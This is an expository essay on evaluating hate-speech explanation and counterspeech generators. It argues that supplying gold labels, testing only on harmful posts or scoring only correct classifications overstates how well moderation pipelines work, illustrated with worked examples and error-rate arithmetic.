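# Why scoring explanations and interventions with the correct label overstates how well moderation systems work

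## Classifying, explaining and intervening in content moderation

Content moderation means reviewing what people post on an online platform and deciding what to do about it. A moderator may leave a post alone, attach a warning to it, limit its spread or delete it. Large platforms receive far more posts than people can read, so software does much of the first sorting. Since 2019, researchers have also been building models that explain to a moderator why a post is hateful, or write a reply to the person who posted it. Much of this research tests the explanations and replies on posts already known to be hateful. On a platform, software must first decide which posts are hateful, and some of those decisions will be wrong.

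### Three tasks and one post

Classifying a post means giving it a label, in the simplest case "harmful" or "harmless". An explanation is generated text that gives the reason for the label. An intervention is generated text addressed to the poster or the audience of a post judged harmful. It can be a warning that appears before the post goes up or a public reply afterwards, which researchers call counterspeech. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common definition of counterspeech requires non-aggressive text that uses credible evidence, factual arguments and alternative viewpoints. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) lists facts, humour, questions, denunciation and warnings of consequences among the usual strategies. A reply may address the poster, the people under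 attack or the bystanders.

The generator is the model, or part of a model, that writes these texts. The pipeline is the whole system, which classifies a post and then explains or intervenes according to its own decision.

Suppose someone writes on a neighbourhood forum, "New neighbours from up north. Time to lock the bikes away." The post contains no rude words, but most readers will take it to mean that northerners steal. If the classifier marks the post as harmful, the generator might produce an explanation and a reply that both fit it. The explanation might be that the post implies people from the north are thieves, and the reply might be, "You can't judge whether people steal by where they come from. Would you consider rewording this?"

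Now suppose the classifier misses the insult and lets the post through. If the pipeline also explains its harmless verdicts, the generator has to defend the wrong one, and it may well do so fluently: "The post reminds neighbours to keep their bicycles secure." The pipeline writes no intervention because the post was labelled harmless, so the new neighbours read it and nobody answers it.

With a different ending, the post becomes harmless: "New neighbours from up north. Time to get the bikes out and show them around." A classifier that has learned to associate talk of outsiders with hostility may raise a false alarm and mark this as harmful. The generator must then explain an insult that isn't there, perhaps by claiming that the post treats northerners as people who need supervision, and a friendly person gets a reply asking them to stop stereotyping.

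Real classifiers make both mistakes, and for similar reasons. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers on tweets whose hatred is indirect, and examined 100 hateful tweets that its best model missed. In 19% of them, the offence lay in an unstated link between two harmless-looking statements, as in the bicycle post. The models also raised false alarms because they too readily marked tweets as hateful when they contained words such as "Jew" or "Black", which often appear in hateful tweets.

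### Where the correct label comes from

Researchers judge whether a moderation decision is right or wrong by comparing it with the gold label, which is the label that annotators gave an item and that the evaluation treats as correct. Annotators are usually crowd workers or trained specialists who read each post with a written definition beside them. In *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019) gave each conversation to three crowd workers, along with Facebook's definition of hate speech, and counted a comment as hate speech when at least two workers did.

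Annotators often disagree about which label is correct, so gold labels are less certain than the name suggests. ElSherief and colleagues used three workers per tweet. A majority agreed on 95.3% of the tweets but all three agreed on only 45.6%, so for about half of the tweets the majority label overrules one of the three workers. In *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive. Training reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. For *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks*, Kulkarni, Masud and colleagues (2023) refined their guidelines until a small expert group reached 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Ten professional annotators then labelled the full collection, and spot checks found agreement of 0.71. About 60% of the disagreements were over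 "provocative" posts, the subtlest of the four categories.

Annotators would probably disagree about the bicycle post too. "Correct" therefore means that a label matches the annotators' final label, and a classifier's error is sometimes just the label that a minority of them chose.

### Four outcomes

A yes-or-no classifier scored against a gold label can be right in two ways and wrong in two. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 posts, 100 of which are harmful.

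| | Classifier answers "harmful" | Classifier answers "harmless" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label "harmful" | 80 caught | 20 misses | 100 |
| Gold label "harmless" | 45 false alarms | 855 rightly passed | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A miss (a false negative) is a harmful item that the classifier calls harmless, and a false alarm (a false positive) is a harmless item that it calls harmful. Three ratios describe the table:

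- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Precision is the share of items classified as harmful that really are harmful: 80 / 125 = 64%.
- Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful: 100 / 1,000 = 10%.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is about 71%. F1 doesn't show how errors divide between misses and false alarms, which matters when a generator follows the classifier because the two lead to quite different failures. The model that Sap and colleagues took to their final test had a respectable F1 of 78.8% for offensiveness, but its precision was 89.8% and its recall only 70.2%, so it missed about three in ten offensive posts. Misses are also more common for some kinds of hate than for others. The best classifier of ElSherief and colleagues labelled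 36.3% of the tweets that incite violence as not hateful, compared with 5.5% of those that threaten or intimidate.

A classifier's precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of posts in the traffic that are harmful. The classifier in the table catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless posts, it would catch 400 and raise 25 false alarms, for a precision of 94%. Harmful posts are much rarer in ordinary traffic. Sap and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 4% of online content is toxic, whereas about 45% of the judgements in their own corpus were "offensive", because they went looking for offensive posts. At a prevalence of 4%, the same classifier would catch 32 harmful posts in every 1,000 and raise 48 false alarms. Its recall would still be 80%, but its precision would fall to 40%, so most of its interventions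 would go to people who had done nothing wrong.

### Scoring generated text

Explanations and interventions are harder to score than labels, which either match the gold label or don't. The usual method is to have people write a reference text for each item and measure how close the generated text comes to it.

The oldest measures count shared words. BLEU, from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that the two texts share. ROUGE-L, from a package that Lin (2004) built for judging summaries, finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length divided by the length of the reference is the recall, and its length divided by the length of the generated text is the precision. The two combine into an F1 as before.

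The bicycle post shows the weakness of this measure. If the reference is "people from the north are thieves", the generated text "people from the north steal" means the same and shares four words with it in order, which gives an F1 of 0.73. "People from the north are friendly" reverses the meaning but scores higher, at 0.83, because it shares five words.

Embedding-based measures compare meanings instead of spellings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word or sentence, so that texts with similar uses get similar numbers. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) computes an embedding for every word in its context, matches each word to the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities in both directions. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher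 than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore is meant to correct that kind of error. Papers that report semantic similarity usually use a simpler measure, which computes one embedding for each whole text and compares the two. Embedding-based measures penalize paraphrase less, but they can still rate two sentences as close when they concern the same group, have the same form and differ in one crucial word.

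The third method is to ask people to rate the text. *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (Hee, Chong and Lee, 2023) uses all three kinds of measure on explanations of hateful memes, which are pictures with text laid over them. The best model by ROUGE-L scored 0.39 out of 1. Human raters gave its explanations 4.63 out of 5 for fluency, close to the 4.94 they gave human-written ones. For relevance, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects the hate implied by the meme, the model got 3.11 and the human writers 4.35. These ratings suggest that fluency is easy for a model to achieve and is a poor guide to whether an explanation is right.

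Interventions are even harder to score, because many different replies can be good and a bland one is always fairly close to the reference reply. Qian and colleagues calculated that, on their data from Gab, a social network that many users joined after Twitter blocked them, a system that answered every hateful conversation with "Please do not use derogatory language" would score 20.4 on ROUGE-L. Their highest-scoring model scored 34.2, so a fixed sentence that ignores the post gets about three fifths of the best score. The automatic scores also failed to identify the model that people preferred. Raters chose its replies as the most effective 41.6% of the time, nearly twice as often as those of the model with the top ROUGE-L score. Bonaldi and colleagues likewise consider human evaluation more reliable. Word overlap is still used, now sometimes alongside a language model acting as judge, as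 with one recent counterspeech dataset described in the survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026).

All these measures require someone to have written a reference for the item or to be willing to rate the generated text. Annotators wrote reference interventions only for posts where they saw something to answer. The friendly bicycle post therefore has none, so a reply sent to it by mistake can't be compared with a reference.

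### How the tasks came apart

For years, computational research on online hate focused mostly on detection. Qian and colleagues argued for going further because people blocked on one platform can continue on another, and because blocking is in tension with free speech. They asked crowd workers to write replies that might curb the hate, trained models on the replies, and named the new task generative hate speech intervention. They also trained detection models on the same conversations, but separately. In the same year, Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues (2019), in *CONAN*, used specialists instead, with more than 100 staff and volunteers from three non-governmental organisations writing replies to anti-Muslim statements composed for the purpose. The writers worked under guidelines to avoid abuse, use credible evidence and be careful with sarcasm.

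Research on explanation developed separately. Sap and colleagues had annotators write down what a post implies about a group. For example, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified. One model produced both the label and the implied statement, but the researchers scored them separately, using precision and recall for the label and text metrics for the statement. ElSherief and colleagues applied the idea to a wider range of indirect hate. They also suggested showing people what their post implies before they publish it, which would turn the explanation into an intervention. Hee and colleagues then extended explanation from text to memes, and stated that their task begins after a person or system has flagged the meme as hateful. They advised caution about using their data to train detectors.

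Studying explanation separately from classification made sense, because writing a decent explanation is difficult enough without a classifier's mistakes affecting the results. But the two have to be combined before anyone can use them. Some recent work changes the order. The system in *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025) writes an interpretation of a meme without knowing the true label, then uses the interpretation to classify it. *PEST* (Rizwan, Swain and colleagues, 2026) objects that earlier explanation and intervention systems for memes were tested with the knowledge that the meme was hateful. Scores obtained this way leave open how well a generator will work in a system that has to find the label itself.

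## Three ways the correct label enters an evaluation

A generator never has to deal with a classifier's mistakes if researchers give it the correct label, test it only on harmful posts, or discard the posts that the classifier got wrong. Many studies combine two of these practices, but each hides different errors, so they need separate definitions:

- Giving the label: the input of the generator under test contains the gold label, something derived from the gold label, or wording that takes harm for granted, and no classifier has made that judgement.
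- Harmful-only testing: every item in the test set has the gold label "harmful".
- Correct-only scoring: a classifier labels every test item, and researchers score the generated text only where that label matches the gold label.

The first two practices produce a gold-conditioned score, which is the average quality of the generator's output when it receives the gold label or only items known to be harmful. The third produces a correct-only score, which is the average over the items the pipeline classified correctly. A pipeline score is the average over all relevant items, including those the pipeline classified wrongly.

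The invented classifier from earlier sorts 1,000 posts, catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 45 harmless ones. The table shows which texts each kind of evaluation would score.

| Evaluation | Explanations | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pipeline | 1,000, of which 65 defend a wrong label | 125 sent, 45 of them to harmless posts; 20 more due but never sent |
| Giving the label | 1,000, all for the right label | 100, one for each harmful post |
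| Harmful-only testing | 100 | 100 |
| Correct-only scoring | 935 | 80 |

The harmful-only row is based on a generator that writes something for every post. If a classifier runs first, a harmful-only test will include its 20 misses but not its 45 false alarms, because false alarms occur only on harmless posts.

### Telling the generator that a post is harmful

*MemeGuard* (Jha, Jain et al., 2024) presents a system that writes interventions for bullying memes in several steps. A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, first answers five questions about the meme. One is a neutral request for a description, and the others are about the meme's bias, stereotype, claims and toxicity. The toxicity question is "What is the toxicity and hate that this meme is spreading?" A filter then drops sentences from the answers that have little to do with the picture. Finally, a language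 model receives the remaining sentences in a prompt that begins "This is a toxic meme" and ends with a request for an intervention.

The friendly bicycle post spreads no hate. If it went through these steps, a model that said what hate it spreads would have to invent some, and the next model would receive the invention as part of the rationale for its reply.

The wording itself is harmless, since a pipeline could use the same prompt after its own classifier had flagged a meme. The statement "This is a toxic meme" would then sometimes be false, and the evaluation would include the generator's output in those cases. In the tests by Jha and colleagues, no classifier runs first and every meme is toxic, so the statement is always true.

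A generator that is told an objection is due seems to need little else to write a fairly relevant one. When GPT-3.5 Turbo received only the words printed on each meme, human raters gave its interventions 3.60 out of 5 for adequacy, meaning relevance to the meme. The full system with the same language model got 4.16, and human writers got 4.87. The model managed this without any information about the picture, although some of the memes probably carry their insult in the words alone. One meme jokes about girls whose eyes don't work but who are called Naina, which is also a Hindi word connected with sight. GPT-3.5 Turbo objected to it in all four set-ups, but Jha and colleagues note that it kept defending people's appearance or accessories, when the meme mocks a physical disability.

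The label can also enter the input indirectly. Qian and colleagues tested two of their generators on complete conversations and again on filtered versions containing only the posts that crowd workers had labelled hateful. The filtered input doesn't show any labels, but selecting it required them. On a platform, a classifier would have to do the filtering, and the best one Qian and colleagues trained on their Reddit data reached an F1 of only 77.5%.

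Filtering made little difference to the scores. For one generator, ROUGE-L rose from 33.8 to 34.2 on the Gab conversations and fell from 29.5 to 28.2 on the Reddit ones. The researchers had removed all conversations without hate from both versions, so this comparison measures only the benefit of knowing which post is hateful when at least one certainly is. It leaves out the benefit of knowing whether a conversation contains any hate, which a system gets wrong when it raises a false alarm.

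Training data can create the same expectation even when the prompt doesn't. The models that Hee and colleagues trained to explain hateful memes received the text and a representation of the picture, but no label. However, every meme in the training set was hateful, and the annotators wrote their reasons in two fixed patterns, both of which name a target and what the meme does to it. A model trained only on such sentences has no examples of explanations of why a meme is harmless, and it will probably produce an accusation for any picture. This doesn't count as giving the label, since the input contains none, but it means that a neutral prompt doesn't prove a generator can recognise a harmless post.

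### Leaving out the harmless posts

HatReD, the dataset that Hee and colleagues built for this task, consists of 3,228 hateful memes, 2,982 for training and 246 for testing. The researchers took them from a Facebook collection of 10,000 memes, most of which are harmless, and wrote explanations only for the hateful ones.

Jha and colleagues made a similar choice for ICMM, their set of 1,000 bullying memes with human-written interventions. Their source contained 3,222 bullying memes and 2,632 harmless ones, all already labelled, but they used none of the harmless memes, which made up 45% of the source. The dataset is small because an annotator needed six to eight minutes to write each intervention, and checking it took another two or three. That doesn't explain why the harmless memes are missing, because they need no intervention and so there is nothing to write. Harmless items take more work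 to include in a test of explanations, where somebody has to write down why each one is harmless.

Adak, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MemeSense*, collected 785 memes from social media, concentrating on those that have no text or hide their harm. Two undergraduates labelled each meme independently, and the researchers kept only the 484 that both called harmful. Their second test set, 985 memes from ICMM, is also harmful-only. The prompt for the system's first stage is neutral even though both test sets contain only harmful memes. It asks whether a meme could be perceived as vulgar, harmful or unethical.

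The 301 memes dropped from this collection include those that both annotators called harmless and those on which they disagreed. Losing the disagreements is a separate problem, because people tend to disagree about subtle posts and a classifier is likely to have trouble with the same ones. The signs of harm in these posts are faint, and the labels the classifier learns from are inconsistent. Suppose annotators are unanimous about 60% of the harmful posts on a platform, and a classifier catches 90% of those but only 60% of the rest. Its recall is 78% on all harmful posts, but 90% on a test restricted to unanimous cases. The generator's score probably rises as well, since a blatant insult is easier to explain than a hint.

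Requiring annotators to agree unanimously makes the gold labels more trustworthy. But a platform can't skip the disputed posts, and there may be many of them. A unanimity rule would remove more than half of the tweets in ElSherief and colleagues' collection of indirect hate. Qian and colleagues kept the conversations on which their workers disagreed and discarded only the reply of the worker in the minority.

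Their data shows most clearly how harmless material can be present in a dataset and absent from the test:

| | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 22,324 | 33,776 |
| Hateful posts | 5,257 | 14,614 |
| Conversations | 5,020 | 11,825 |
| Conversations containing hate | 3,847 | 11,169 |
| Conversations dropped from the intervention task | 1,173 | 656 |

The same paper gave its detectors harmless posts but never gave its generators a harmless conversation. The 1,829 dropped conversations would have made an unusually good test because they are likely to trigger false alarms. Qian and colleagues found their conversations by searching for hate keywords, so each dropped conversation contains a suspicious word but, according to the workers, no hate.

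Other counterspeech collections contained no harmless items from the start. The survey by Bonaldi and colleagues lists 14,988 items in CONAN, a collection written with non-governmental organisations, and each item pairs a hateful statement with a reply. Multi-target CONAN, which covers more groups, has 5,003 such pairs. According to the survey, these pairs are the most common form of counterspeech data. A researcher who tests a generator on an existing dataset will therefore test it only on harmful statements by default.

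The habit continues in *FC-CONAN* (Junqueras, Boudin and colleagues, 2026), which covers all 5,805 pairings of 45 hateful messages with 129 replies. It was designed to test systems that choose a reply from a stock. CONAN was poorly suited to this because it marks only a few of the suitable pairings. The new dataset marks the missing pairings, but it still can't test whether a system correctly chooses no reply.

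*Counter with Evidence!* (2026) introduces FactualCS, a dataset that sorts hate speech into five types: stereotype, misinformation, conspiracy, dehumanization and non-factual hate. The system built on it begins with a component called the Hate Speech Analyst, which predicts attributes of a message that later steps use to write a reply. If the component has to choose among these five types, it can't answer that a message isn't hateful, so the options presuppose harm, as a leading question would.

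### Scoring only the correct decisions

Correct-only scoring requires a system that makes a decision as well as writing a text, so it cannot be used for many of the generators above, which never decide whether a post is harmful. The clearest example, e-ViL, comes from outside moderation. It is a benchmark for models that answer questions about images and explain their answers, and it rates explanations only where the answer was right.

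This practice is closer to real use than the other two, because the classifier runs and the generator depends on its output. But it excludes the text generated after the classifier makes a mistake. In the table of 1,000 posts, it would leave out the 20 explanations that defend an insult, the 45 that accuse an innocent person, and the 45 interventions that go with those accusations.

Scoring explanations only on correctly classified posts also makes systems hard to compare, because each classifier selects its own test set. Suppose one classifier catches 80 harmful posts, including many subtle ones, and another catches only the 50 most blatant. The same generator will probably get a higher correct-only score with the second classifier, because it has to explain only the easy cases. Readers who see only the scores may well choose the worse system, but reporting both classifiers' recall would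 at least let them suspect the problem.

### Three similar-sounding problems

Researchers use "label leakage" for a different problem, in which the label passes from the generated text to the model that scores it, rather than from the annotators to the generator. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examined measures that rate an explanation by how much it helps another model guess the correct answer. An explanation can score well on such a measure by repeating the answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one existing measure gave 0.406 to explanations that merely stated the answer and 0.138 to explanations built from human-written facts.

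Teacher forcing trains a model to predict each word of a reference text from the reference's earlier words rather than from the model's own output. Qian and colleagues used it for all three of their generators. It supplies the correct words but not the correct harm labels, and it is not used when the model replies to a test item.

Test contamination means that a model was trained on the test items and may have memorized the answers. Testing on new posts solves that problem, but those posts can still all be harmful. A contaminated test may also include harmless posts and withhold their labels.

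### Hard cases

Some evaluations contain gold labels without giving the generator any unfair help. Rizwan and colleagues put up to eight training memes with their gold labels into the prompt, but they supply only a generated caption with the test meme, so its label isn't revealed. One way to check for unfair help is to ask whether a platform could have assembled the same input before anyone had judged the new post. It could here, because the example memes are old and already labelled. A prompt whose examples were all hateful would be more doubtful, since it would suggest that the next meme is hateful too.

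A single model that writes both the label and the explanation also passes this check if it receives only the post. *MemeIntel* (Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model on its own dataset, MemeXplain, which adds explanations to Facebook's hateful memes and to a set of Arabic memes. The hateful-meme test set has 1,250 harmless memes and 750 hateful ones. GPT-4o wrote a reference explanation for each, using a prompt that included the gold label and an instruction not to change it. The tested model isn't given the gold label. It receives the meme, chooses a label and explains its choice.

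When that model chooses the wrong label, the reference explanation supports the opposite verdict, so the text score should fall. In one example, the model called a harmless pun hateful, and its explanation got a BERTScore of 0.63. Its explanation of a racist meme that it had labelled correctly got 0.87. The pun's score is lower, but 0.63 is still high for an explanation of an insult that doesn't exist.

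Human ratings may be even more generous. Kmainasi and colleagues told their raters to judge plausibility by how well an explanation supports the label, even if they disagreed with the label. On a sample of 100 hateful-meme explanations from the trained model, plausibility averaged 4.43 out of 5. The model mislabels about 20% of the memes in the full test set. If 20 of the 100 explanations had defended a wrong label and each had received the minimum score of 1, the average could have been at most 4.2, even if the other 80 had all scored 5. Either the sample contained fewer mistakes, or raters gave some defences of wrong labels higher marks than that. A test that includes harmless items and scores every decision can therefore still be lenient towards errors because of what raters are asked to judge.

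Even when a model produces its own label, its explanations may also be tested only on harmful content. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason about a meme before labelling it. The paper tests the labels on 500 harmless and 500 hateful memes, but tests the reasoning only on the 246 hateful memes from HatReD, which have human-written explanations for comparison. A language model scored each explanation from 0 to 10, and one version of its instructions set a maximum of 2 whenever the model had called the meme not hateful. That rule penalizes missed hateful memes, but false alarms go unpenalized because the reasoning test includes no harmless memes.

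The rule barely changed the results. The best model scored 6.3 with it and 6.2 under the original instructions, which lacked it. Perhaps the judge was already giving low marks to reasoning that found no hate where the reference described some. The rest of the instructions' wording changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

The last hard case is a generator that may answer that nothing is wrong with a post. Some generators do so even when the prompt assumes harm. The language model FLAN-T5 was given the meme about Naina and told that it was toxic, but its output was an apology and a statement that the meme contained no toxicity or hate. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor handling of mixed Hindi and English, and the answer was wrong by the gold label. But every meme in ICMM is toxic, so that answer is always wrong on this test. A generator that labels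 every post harmful loses no marks for failing to distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones, and may outscore one that sometimes finds no harm. Allowing the answer that nothing is wrong makes misses visible in a harmful-only test, but that answer can earn credit only if some of the posts are harmless.

More datasets now include such posts. *AHA-Memes* (2026) labels 5,000 Arabic memes as hateful or not and marks the harmless ones as humour, sarcasm or other, so researchers can see which kinds of harmless meme a classifier mistakes for hate. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) works with written rationales. Its hateful-meme test set has the same 1,250 harmless and 750 hateful items as MemeXplain's, and 746 of the 1,134 items in its Arabic test set are not propaganda.

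These additions mostly help with labels and explanations. For interventions, researchers could start with two groups of examples that earlier projects set aside, the 2,632 harmless memes in ICMM's source and the 1,829 conversations in which Qian and colleagues found a hate keyword but no hate.

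## Why the pipeline's score is lower

A pipeline usually does worse than its generator would with the correct labels, because the classifier in front of the generator makes mistakes. On harmful posts, the loss depends on how many the classifier misses, how well the generator would have handled them, and what the pipeline does with them instead. False alarms add to the loss, and can add more than the missed posts do when harmful posts are rare.

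### The gap on harmful posts

Suppose every post in a test has the gold label "harmful", and each output gets a score from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). Four quantities determine the results:

- r is the classifier's recall, so 1 − r is the share of harmful posts it misses.
- q_c is the generator's average quality on the caught posts.
- q_m is the average quality the generator would reach on the missed posts if researchers gave it the gold label.
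- v_m is the average value of what the pipeline really produces for the missed posts.

For interventions, v_m is normally 0, because a post labelled harmless gets no reply. Rizwan and colleagues' system, for example, writes an intervention only when it predicts that a meme is hateful. Explanations can be missing for the same reason. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains why it flagged a text, so a hateful text it misses gets no explanation. If a pipeline also explains why it labels posts harmless, v_m is the value of an explanation that defends the wrong label, such as the claim that the insulting bicycle post is a reminder about locks.

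The three scores are then:

- Correct-only score = q_c
- Gold-conditioned score = r·q_c + (1 − r)·q_m
- Pipeline score = r·q_c + (1 − r)·v_m

The last two differ only in their second term. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap:

Gold-conditioned score − pipeline score = (1 − r)(q_m − v_m)

In words, the gap is the share of harmful posts that the classifier misses, multiplied by the average loss on each of them.

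Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful posts. The generator averages 0.70 on those posts and would average 0.50 on the rest if given the correct label, but in the pipeline it writes nothing after a miss and scores 0. The correct-only score is 0.70, the gold-conditioned score is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66, and the pipeline score is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56. The gold-conditioned score therefore overstates the pipeline's performance by 0.10, and the correct-only score overstates it by 0.14.

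The scores come in this order whenever the missed posts are harder to write about than the caught ones (q_c > q_m) and a text written with the correct label is better than what the pipeline produces without it (q_m > v_m).

The image-question benchmark *e-ViL* (2021) builds the case v_m = 0 into its overall score. It multiplies the average rating of the explanations that accompany correct answers by the model's score for answering, so every explanation of a wrong answer counts as zero. The paper calls this a simplified scenario, but the calculation can change which model ranks higher. On one set of questions, the model RVT scored higher than the model PJ-X for its explanations (67.1 to 65.4) but lower for its answers (68.6 to 76.4), which left it with a lower overall score (46.0 to 49.9).

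### When the label's origin matters

The formulas use the same q_c in all three scores, which assumes that the generator writes the same text about a caught post whether the label "harmful" came from annotators or the classifier. This assumption is safe for a generator that receives only the post and the label, since its input is identical in both cases. If the generator picks its words partly at random, the texts will differ but their average quality won't.

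*Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2021) calls this design predict-then-explain and compares it with two others. A joint model writes the label and the explanation together, while an explain-then-predict model writes the explanation first and derives the label from it. Neither takes a label as input, so researchers can't supply the correct one or measure q_m directly. When they test such a model only on harmful posts, its average score already includes its misses, so that average is the pipeline score for harmful posts.

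The assumption is weaker when the generator receives more than a label. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) uses a model whose explanation generator receives the question, the predicted answer and the internal features that another component used to predict it. A moderation pipeline might similarly pass on features or a confidence score. A post that the classifier only just recognized as harmful could then get a more hesitant reply than it would with a plain gold label. If the gold label raises the average quality on caught posts by d, the gap grows by r·d.

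### Adding the false alarms

All three formulas leave out harmless posts. A classifier that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%, so the gap would be zero and all three scores would be equal, even though every harmless post would be wrongly flagged.

Some language models come close to this when they act as moderators. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for such models, Llama-3.1-8B missed 8% of harmful content but wrongly flagged 85% of benign content. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% and wrongly flagged 10%. With the generator from the worked example, the gap would be 0.04 for Llama and 0.27 for OLMo. Llama's pipeline score on harmful posts would also be twice OLMo's, 0.64 against 0.32, although no platform could use a system that flags most harmless posts. Both are small open models, and others in the benchmark were more balanced, but models with fewer false alarms tended to miss more harmful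 content.

Combining detectors involves the same trade-off. The system of Liartis and colleagues runs two detection methods and flags a text if either detects hate. It catches at least as many hateful texts as either method would alone, but it also collects the false alarms of both. A test using only harmful texts would count any additional hate the system catches but none of its false alarms.

Including false alarms requires three more quantities: the prevalence p, the false-alarm rate f (the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags), and the cost c of one false alarm, on the same scale as quality. The net value of the pipeline per post is then:

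p × pipeline score − (1 − p) × f × c

A random sample of ordinary posts is the best guide to realistic prevalence. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022. Hate speech made up 0.7% of them on average, and less than 2% in each of the eight languages and four countries. That is well below the 4% ceiling that Sap and colleagues cite for toxic content, probably in part because ordinary insults didn't count as hate.

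At a prevalence of 1%, 100,000 posts include 1,000 harmful ones. The invented classifier from earlier, with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce:

- 800 warranted interventions, with 200 harmful posts missed
- 4,950 unwarranted interventions, which is 5% of the 99,000 harmless posts

Its precision falls from 40% at a prevalence of 4% to about 14% (800 / 5,750), so roughly six out of seven interventions go to people who did nothing wrong. If the warranted interventions average 0.70 for quality and the unwarranted ones score zero, the average across all interventions is about 0.10.

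Such results surprise people because they tend to judge a test by its error rate and forget how rare the condition is. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) describes using counts instead of percentages as a known remedy.

False alarms can cancel most of the benefit even if each one does little harm. In the example, there are 4.95 false alarms for every harmful post, so the net value per harmful post is 0.56 − 4.95c, where c is the harm of an unwarranted reply relative to the good a perfect reply does. If c is 0.1, the net value is about 0.07. If c is above about 0.11, the platform would do better not to intervene.

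A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts would produce only 0.05 false alarms per harmful post, so a penalty of 0.10 per false alarm would lower the result by 0.005. Adding harmless posts to a test therefore only partly fixes the problem. Researchers also have to weight the false alarms by how common harmful posts are on the platform where the system will run.

The right value of c depends partly on values. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) examines a European Union law that requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. The paper treats each false positive as a violation of freedom of expression and each false negative as a failure to act against discriminatory content. A mistaken reply interferes with speech less than a mistaken deletion does, so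 c should be lower for replies, though wrongly accusing someone of bigotry in public still does harm.

Wei and colleagues recommend precision and recall because plain accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, is misleading when harm is rare. The classifier in the example labels 94.9% of posts correctly, but one that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99%.

A platform could have moderators check each flag before a reply goes out. That would prevent most unwarranted interventions, but the moderators would have to read 5,750 posts to send 800 replies, and they would never see the 200 missed posts. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that, with the best public detectors they tested, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to deal with more than 80% of hate. For English, that means 5.1 million tweets a day.

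### Three premises

The argument against treating a gold-conditioned score as a measure of a moderation system has three premises:

1. Classifiers make errors.
2. What a pipeline produces after an error is worth less than what the generator would produce with the correct label.
3. Readers take the generator's score as the score of the whole system.

The algebra depends on the claims about errors and their consequences. Showing that anyone is misled also requires the claim about readers, which depends on how a paper presents its results. Readers are less likely to misread the generator's score if the paper reports recall and the false-alarm rate beside it. Without those figures, they can't correct the score.

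### Better classifiers

Classifiers make many errors in ordinary traffic. In the *HateDay* sample, the best detector did not achieve both precision and recall above 50% for any language or country. These were public models from 2024, and platforms may have better private ones. Newer classifiers can also have far fewer false alarms. *Bielik Guard* (2026) introduces Polish safety classifiers that wrongly flagged 0.63% to 0.73% of real user prompts, compared with 4.70% for a rival model. To get rates this low, the developers accepted recall that was 4 to 15 percentage points lower on a test made up mostly of crime-related prompts.

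The table shows how such improvements would change the results for 100,000 posts at 1% prevalence, if q_m stays at 0.50 and v_m at 0. The 0.7% rate is close to the Polish classifiers' rate, and the other figures are invented.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Gap on harmful posts | Warranted interventions | Unwarranted interventions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 0.10 | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
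| 80% | 0.7% | 0.10 | 800 | 693 | 54% |
| 95% | 1% | 0.025 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.005 | 990 | 99 | 91% |

Raising recall from 80% to 95% removes three quarters of the gap on harmful posts. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% removes four fifths of the unwarranted interventions, but those that remain still outnumber the warranted ones. At 80% recall, a platform that wanted nine in ten interventions to be warranted would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, or one mistake in every 1,100 harmless posts.

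*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) applies the same reasoning to detecting abusive accounts. It discusses a method designed for a platform where about 5% of accounts are abusive. The accounts of child sexual abuse offenders are probably orders of magnitude rarer, so a classifier would need much lower error rates to find them with comparable precision.

Better classifiers therefore address concerns about misses well, but they address concerns about false alarms less well. They also don't make a gold-conditioned score more informative, because a reader still needs the error rates to tell whether the gap is 0.10 or 0.005.

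### Partial credit for the wrong label

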